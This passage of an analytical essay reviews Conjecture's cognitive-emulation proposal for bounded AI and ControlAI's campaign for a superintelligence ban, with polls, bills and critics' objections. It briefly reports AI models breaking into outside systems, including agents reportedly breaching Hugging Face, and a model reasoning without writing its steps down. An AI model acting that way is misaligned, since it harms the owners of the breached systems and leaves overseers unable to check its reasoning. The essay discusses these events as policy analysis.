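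The three questioners also doubted that understanding a system is enough to predict it, because someone who fully understood a two-year-old's brain still could not say what it would be able to do at thirty. Developers could avoid this problem by stopping a CoEm from learning after deployment, but that would make it less useful. The questioners also thought people were hard to redirect, because new incentives usually change what a person does without changing what they want.

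Other readers worried about strategy. One massively lowered their expectations of Conjecture. They argued that a small organisation usually helps by producing tools that others can add to their own systems, whereas a CoEm would have almost no effect unless Conjecture succeeded extraordinarily. Someone replied that other researchers neglect such gambles, which often produce great results. The first reader would have liked the project much more seven years earlier, but thought it was now too late.

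Another commenter estimated that finishing in two or three years would take hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and guessed that Conjecture had a few million. The commenter based the cost estimate partly on the difficulty of emulating the brain's circuits, which Leahy and Alfour had said they would not do. But their own Deep Blue comparison also suggests that the work would be slow and expensive.

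### Research record and later history

Conjecture's earlier research gave outsiders little reason to take the plan on trust. In June 2023, anonymous critics said most of its published work was low in quality, with unclear assumptions and cherry-picked evidence. They thought that even combined, the work would not meet the standard of a workshop paper. Conjecture called their review a hit piece that did not engage with its current direction, but agreed that its research output had been weak and said it had already admitted this publicly.

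Conjecture's complaint about how critics had treated its current direction was unfair, because it had published so little about cognitive emulation that they had hardly anything to assess. The critics suggested that Conjecture share the details privately with a few trusted researchers, which would have met most of its concerns about secrecy. By then, many of the staff who studied the internal workings of models had left after the change of direction.

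Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) made the idea more concrete. It described libraries of small AI routines for human-level tasks, with a person overseeing the whole system, and ruled out autonomous agents and ever-larger models. It said that this approach, if done well, would leave misuse as the main risk instead of misalignment. But the routines still used language models, which are Magic. Conjecture could make the opaque parts smaller and restrict what they could do, as in the refund example, but this didn't mean understanding how they worked.

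The boldest claims came from Leahy (2024) in *2 Years*, a post marking Conjecture's second anniversary. He wrote that the company was "all in on CoEm" and could build systems that combined language models with ordinary software and performed basic steps with perfect accuracy. A CoEm might write worse poetry than GPT-4, he said, but it would carry out ten simple tasks in order every time. He also said the company was already working with its first enterprise customers. Perfect accuracy would stop errors from accumulating, but Leahy gave no test results, and language models rarely do anything perfectly.

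Ten months later, Leahy and Alfour (2024) made more modest claims in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*. They presented cognitive emulation as the last of five phases, although they said they had already done a fair amount of work on it. The earlier phases covered basic infrastructure, a new programming language called CTAC, and ways to add more tasks and then harder ones. They wanted a training method that would let developers add one piece of knowledge to a model, check how it had generalised and undo the change if necessary. They called this research highly speculative. They also imagined training a model on patterns without facts, so that people could add every fact deliberately, but said this was too expensive for them.

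Leahy and Alfour's best example was Voyager, a system built by others. In it, GPT-4 plays the video game Minecraft by writing short programs, which it can reuse in later ones. The model acts on the game only through this code, which people can read. But the two pointed out that the collection deteriorated as it grew, from sensible programs such as "craftChest" to ones like "mineFiveCoalOresV2". People can read each of these programs and still lose track of what the whole collection does.

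The roadmap also appeared on LessWrong, under the title *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*. One reader there complained that Conjecture had stopped focusing on extinction and was ranting about AI-generated art and useful coding assistants. The roadmap does warn that humanity is unlikely to survive being replaced by AI, but much more of it is about bad software and junk content.

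Conjecture's products were modest. It introduced Verbalize, a transcription service, in early 2023 and Tactics, a platform for building AI applications, in 2024. The newest articles on Conjecture's home page are tutorials from December 2024 on making simple games with Tactics.

The agenda now looks inactive. Conjecture's research page, *Ensuring a good future with advanced AI systems*, still named cognitive emulation as the agenda in November 2026, but the newest item listed was the 2024 roadmap. Leahy had left in March. The articles listed under cognitive emulation are proposals, introductions and company news, and none reports an experiment. Conjecture has a secrecy policy, so it may have unpublished results, but outsiders can't count them as evidence for the proposal.

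### After the success of large models

Since 2023, the large models trained end to end that Leahy and Alfour wanted to avoid have become far more capable. This does not refute the case for bounded systems, because they never predicted that large models would stall and conceded from the start that their own method would be slower.

It does count against Leahy's commercial argument. He called CoEm "the AI businesses actually want to buy" and said that companies did not want "a quirky brain in a jar with a personality disorder". Many companies bought general models anyway, because a general model that sometimes fails can still be more useful than a reliable one that does much less. At least in the products Conjecture sold, reliability has not made up for the difference in ability.

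The safety argument is still untested because Conjecture never showed a CoEm capable enough to test it. In 2026, Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, the kind of thing a bounded system should be unable to do. Such incidents strengthen the case for a bounded system, but they don't show that anyone can build one.

Developers could still adopt parts of the proposal. A former Conjecture intern wrote in February 2024 that boundedness is a matter of degree. Developers increase it when they use a smaller model or move more of a model's reasoning into steps that people can check. Ordinary AI agents already do some of their work in readable code, although a large model usually decides what the code should do. Claude Mythos 5.2, however, is skilled at reasoning that it doesn't write down, which makes it less bounded.

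A full CoEm would also need protection from faster competitors. The former intern said the agenda assumes international enforcement against unsafe AI, and the 2024 roadmap assumes people choose not to go straight for superintelligence. Without such enforcement or restraint, CoEms would probably arrive too late to help.

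## Stopping the race: institutions, politics and advocacy

Only governments could enforce limits like these, but Alfour thought they were unfit to manage powerful technology even before he worried about AI. His graph shows the blast radius a million dollars can buy growing until it covers the Earth, and he uses it mostly to criticize institutions. He told Greenberg that one test of institutions is how people would react if someone found a way to build nuclear weapons for less than a thousand dollars each. In the actual world everyone would be afraid, but with good institutions people would be thrilled, because they could use the bombs to reshape land or change the weather without worrying about an attack.

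Probably no institution could pass this test. If bombs were that cheap, one murderous buyer in a million would be too many, and a government could hardly find that buyer without watching everyone.

Alfour joked that designing better institutions was above his pay grade, but he described some of their properties. Every law would expire unless legislators renewed it. A country thinking of raising the minimum wage would try it in one city first, and it might also learn from an anarcho-capitalist city and a communist one. A president could regularly poll every PhD in a field, or every citizen. He thinks people lack the ambition for this more than they lack the intelligence. In the late 18th century a movement set out to build better institutions, whereas today's progress movement mostly cares about technology and growth. Greenberg was warier and thought the United States would do better to follow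 its old constitution more carefully. Alfour agreed it wasn't obvious that anyone could design better institutions now.

He also wants stricter rules for people with large audiences. Group chats of fewer than 100 people would have very strong privacy, and someone with fewer than 1,000 followers could say almost anything short of inciting violence. Anyone with more than a million followers would have duties like a newspaper's, with stricter limits on spreading false news or attacking private individuals. Judges would decide what was false, because he doesn't want a Ministry of Truth. He regards this as a first draft that countries should test and revise.

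Trial and error is a poor fit for superintelligence, though, if the first failure could rule out a second attempt. One city can test a minimum wage before the rest of the country adopts it, but a test of superintelligence could not be confined to one place. An expiry date would also make a ban risky, since it might lapse while legislators were busy with something else. Alfour would presumably answer that a ban keeps trial and error possible for everything else.

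### Who drives the race

*The Compendium* blames the race on rich individuals driven by ideology. It says large technology companies now back them and governments soon will too. The main drivers, whom it calls utopists, want to build AGI because they expect it to create a utopia. It also describes accelerationists, who think technology is always good; zealots, who want AI to succeed humanity; and opportunists, who want to make money.

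A reader of the document asked in 2026 whether the developers were driven more by ideology than by profit. The answer matters for policy because legal liability that made the work unprofitable would stop a company motivated by profit, but might not stop one motivated by ideology. Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, has collected figures on the industry's political spending. Washington lobbyists received nearly $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. A political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm a16z raised more than $125 million to spend against candidates who favour regulation. Any profitable industry might spend this way, so the figures are weak evidence of ideology, but they support Alfour's view that AI policy is an adversarial game and that safety researchers who treat it as a shared search for good rules are naive.

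Alfour thinks much of the AI safety community has ended up helping the wrong side. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026), published in February 2026, he uses "the Spectre" to mean a dynamic that keeps producing respectable alternatives to telling people plainly about the risk of extinction. A worried investor can put money into Anthropic. A worried engineer can join a company's safety team or test models for an outside evaluator, and a policy expert can join a think tank that almost never mentions extinction to politicians. Each choice is defensible, but Alfour argues that together they left the public and politicians uninformed for ten years while the companies got a head start.

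*What just happened?*, a separate history of the field, similarly argues that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI's capabilities and helped the three leading AGI companies push ahead in the name of safety.

The pattern Alfour describes is weaker evidence than he thinks, because it would look much the same if people honestly disagreed about what helps. His own campaign also depends on some of the work he dismisses. One commenter looked up a speech on superintelligence by Ben Lake, a British MP who supports ControlAI's campaign, and found that Lake talked a lot about experiments by Apollo, one of the evaluation groups. Another pointed out that campaigners can only tell politicians how AI systems fail because somebody has spent years testing those systems.

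### Gradual release and safety-minded companies

Alfour calls OpenAI's habit of frequent, small releases "frog boiling". He thinks Sam Altman, its chief executive, released many systems between GPT-4 and GPT-5 so that the public and regulators would get used to each one. No single release then stands out as the moment to object. He also told Greenberg that the companies had already spent a lot of money on lobbying and public relations to shift the blame for failures.

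OpenAI has defended the same practice as a way for society to learn. It argues that if AI arrives gradually, people can discover its faults and write rules for it while mistakes still do little harm. They would get no such practice if a company worked in secret for years and then released a huge advance. Both sides expect people to adapt to each release, but they disagree about whether people learn from this or become desensitized.

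The public could still be alarmed about AI in September 2026. Jacob Coxon's resignation post, which accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him. He put the odds of human extinction within ten years above 10% and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Readers were shocked because insiders had told them something new that they had not learned by using chatbots, and Alfour says alarm has to start this way.

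After reports that OpenAI's agents had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, the legislators behind the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois called for an independently verified pact to pace AI development, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. OpenAI was unveiling GPT-6 Astra at the time.

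Anthropic justifies its existence differently, arguing that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier, where they can study the strongest models and set standards for others. Hubinger's warning is some evidence for this, because it carried weight partly due to his job. But the argument fails if governments can stop the race, because powerful AI is then not inevitable, and companies that build it on the assumption that it is inevitable help bring it about.

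### Slow growth, and plans for several futures

The slow, stepwise growth that Alfour would accept requires an international agreement. In Hastings-Woodhouse's podcast *Gabe Alfour on why AI alignment is hard*, Alfour argued for preventing superintelligence for at least the next two decades.

*The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* objects that campaigners for a slowdown never explain why going slower would lead to more care or better decisions. It makes one exception, for Eliezer Yudkowsky's plan to wait until people can enhance human intelligence. Alfour does give a reason, which is that he wants time to develop a science of human values and better institutions. But he also says that people still live under constitutions about 250 years old and have lost the drive to improve them, and twenty years looks like a short time to reverse that.

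Alfour advises governments that cannot judge the technical arguments to assign some probability to AI going well, some to one team using it to dominate everyone else, and some to extinction. They can then either find a plan that works in all three cases or prepare separate plans with specific triggers. For instance, a government could decide now which test result would make it halt large training runs. Alfour thinks governments are instead waiting for experts to agree, which won't happen. He says even an age of plenty would go badly if it arrived before governments had prepared for it.

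He also wants "forced debates" between the heads of AI companies and the directors of safety groups, though he didn't say who would compel them to take part. He wants academic debates too, between the companies' alignment leads and outside researchers. The two sides would look for a course of action that suits both, which an undecided government could then use.

### From The Compendium to lawmakers' offices

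Leahy and colleagues ended The Compendium with suggestions for readers, which one reader on LessWrong found timid. The reader complained that The Compendium says almost everyone is approaching the most important issue in the world in the wrong way, but then advises people to post on Twitter and talk to their friends. Nobody, the reader argued, would leave a good job for that. Leahy and colleagues replied that they had written mainly for newcomers. They had also cut the closing section that committed readers needed most, on how civic action, communication and coordination would add up to preventing extinction, because they couldn't make the point clearly enough before their deadline.

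ControlAI has offered two more ambitious plans. The first, *A Narrow Path*, appeared in October 2024, the same month as The Compendium. Miotti lists it as his own work and names Alfour as a co-author only of The Compendium. *A Narrow Path* has three phases. Countries would first prohibit superintelligence for 20 years, along with AI that improves other AI or can break out of its environment, and would license other powerful systems. They would then build international institutions strong enough to survive rivalry between states. Researchers would wait until those institutions were in place before working out how to build transformative AI that stays under human control.

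Alfour says he originated the Direct Institutional Plan, which treats politics as a sequence of four steps: getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them and getting them to act. ControlAI gets attention with advertisements for the public and cold emails for politicians, whom it then briefs in person. It mostly skips persuasion, because Alfour finds that lawmakers care about extinction risk once they hear about it. In little more than a year, ControlAI briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 of them publicly supported its campaign, although policy experts had warned Alfour that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction or binding rules.

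Miotti has since counted more than 130 supporters, and ControlAI reports briefing over 300 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour write in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that in Canada one employee with no policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year and helped bring about several parliamentary hearings. Leahy and Alfour also testified to the Canadian House of Commons ethics committee in December 2025. In the United States, ControlAI has helped citizens send over 195,000 messages asking their representatives to support a ban. Alfour had wished for something much like this when he told Greenberg that social media should have a button that lets an annoyed user email an MP.

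A commenter on the Spectre post was not impressed by the 112, counting only 35 from the 650-member House of Commons and the rest from the House of Lords or the Welsh, Scottish and Northern Irish legislatures. The commenter looked up five of the MPs and found that one had spoken about superintelligence, while the others had said nothing about AI or had talked about deepfakes and data centres. Alfour replied that he was only showing the experts had been wrong about what politicians would listen to. The figures do support that claim, but the post also implies that his approach works better than the ones he attacks, which they don't show.

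Miotti and colleagues are proud that they can give anyone on their staff a number like this and ask them to raise it, with no danger of self-deception. Alfour should be suspicious of that, because he complains that AI developers improve whatever their tests measure and then mistake the score for alignment. A campaign can similarly collect signatures without changing anyone's priorities.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP listed as a supporter in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, went further in September 2026 by introducing an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted. The bill would make developing superintelligence a crime and require the government to seek a global ban, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills of this kind very rarely become law.

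### Honesty as a rule of conduct

Alfour defends speaking plainly on grounds of honesty as well as results. In the comments under the Spectre post, he argued that people who believe in extinction risk and work in AI policy are being dishonest if they don't make that belief abundantly clear. For example, he said that if staff at the UK AI Security Institute mainly care about extinction, its report on AI trends should mention it. He thought that people who had defended silence as a tactic had frightened honest people into joining them.

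This is a good argument against hiding one's reasons. It is less convincing against someone who puts the risk at 2% and works on evaluations because they think the work is useful. ControlAI's own record is also disputed. Alfour admits that it once campaigned against deepfakes partly to get funding started. A commenter called that campaign misleading and probably in bad faith, which Alfour denied, pointing to the campaign's policy report. He had told Greenberg that debates should be free of insults, but he accused one critic in this thread of errors in "basic reading comprehension" and said they had "simply got triggered".

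### Can money and awareness produce a ban?

In April 2026 Miotti and colleagues estimated that ControlAI would have about a 10% chance of securing an international ban with a budget of $50 million a year, and about 30% with $500 million. The smaller budget would pay for campaigns in the other G7 countries, roughly two billion ad views and about 18 people to brief the US Congress. Readers of the LessWrong version noticed a footnote saying that the probabilities came mostly from gut feeling. Two of the authors had guessed separately and arrived at similar numbers. One reader asked why the larger budget gave a 30% chance and not 3% or 0.3%, which the post doesn't explain. The authors changed the post's original title, *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*.

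The plan assumes that lack of awareness is the main obstacle, but polls suggest that a lot of people are already aware. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), AP-NORC found that 64% of American adults held that view and only 8% thought development was too slow. A September Quinnipiac poll, reported in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Alfour seems right that people need little persuading.

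But public concern has produced little law, perhaps because people can worry about AI and still vote on other issues. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a survey in which 89% of Britons wanted an independent AI regulator with real powers, and a 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted safety rules even if they slowed development. Yet Britain's AI bill stalled, the EU delayed parts of its AI Act, and US federal policy mostly removed obstacles for the industry.

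Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* doubts that protests about future superintelligence can rally many people, and suggests that the movement should have built a broader coalition before sounding the alarm. Miotti and colleagues deliberately avoid building such a coalition. They think people who vaguely dislike AI will settle for half-measures, and that only people who understand the risk of extinction will accept the economic and military costs of a ban. They may be right about what a ban requires, but Americans were already turning against AI over jobs and electricity bills, and those voters could help to pass weaker laws sooner. ControlAI does support some narrower measures. The Office of Congressman Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran introduce bill* lists it among the backers of a bill requiring AI systems to have a kill switch.

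Congress reacted to the September debate. Senator Bernie Sanders had already become the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill he introduced with Representative Greg Casar would also pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", in the words of the Office of Senator Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*. The bill has little chance in a Republican Congress. A bipartisan bill that Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were negotiating looks more likely to pass, and LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, relays a report that Coxon's resignation largely motivated it. An insider's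 candid post may have influenced Congress as much in a week as ControlAI's briefings did in a year, though senators who had already heard of superintelligence were perhaps quicker to take the post seriously.

### Could awareness make things worse?

Several LessWrong readers feared that ControlAI's plan would backfire. They argued that warnings about AI had helped inspire the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that a government that learned how powerful superintelligence would be might decide to build it first. One of the plan's authors answered that entrepreneurs start companies with or without such warnings, whereas democratic governments tend towards caution because they spread decisions among many people. A critic replied that politicians' job is to get power.

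President Trump's speech to the United Nations in September supports the critic. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Miotti and colleagues could answer that he has heard only about the benefits of winning, not the danger. But the risk of extinction had been in the news for weeks by then, and a leader who knows about the danger may still prefer to run the risk before China does.

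Other countries would also have to believe that a ban was being kept. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and check compliance by tracking AI chips. People could keep using today's safe applications. Chips are fairly easy to count, but better algorithms would let violators do more with fewer chips, so the agreement would also have to restrict some research. One commenter on the Spectre post accepted the case for stopping AGI but still found such restrictions repellent, because they might mean handing governments control over hardware, software and private life.

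The US government has shown that it can act quickly against an AI company. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and it allowed them back on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now licenses models in practice. So a president could restrain AI companies without waiting for Congress. But the order affected the release of finished models, and a ban on superintelligence would have to stop companies from training it. The order also lasted less than three weeks, and Alfour wants a prohibition of at least twenty years.
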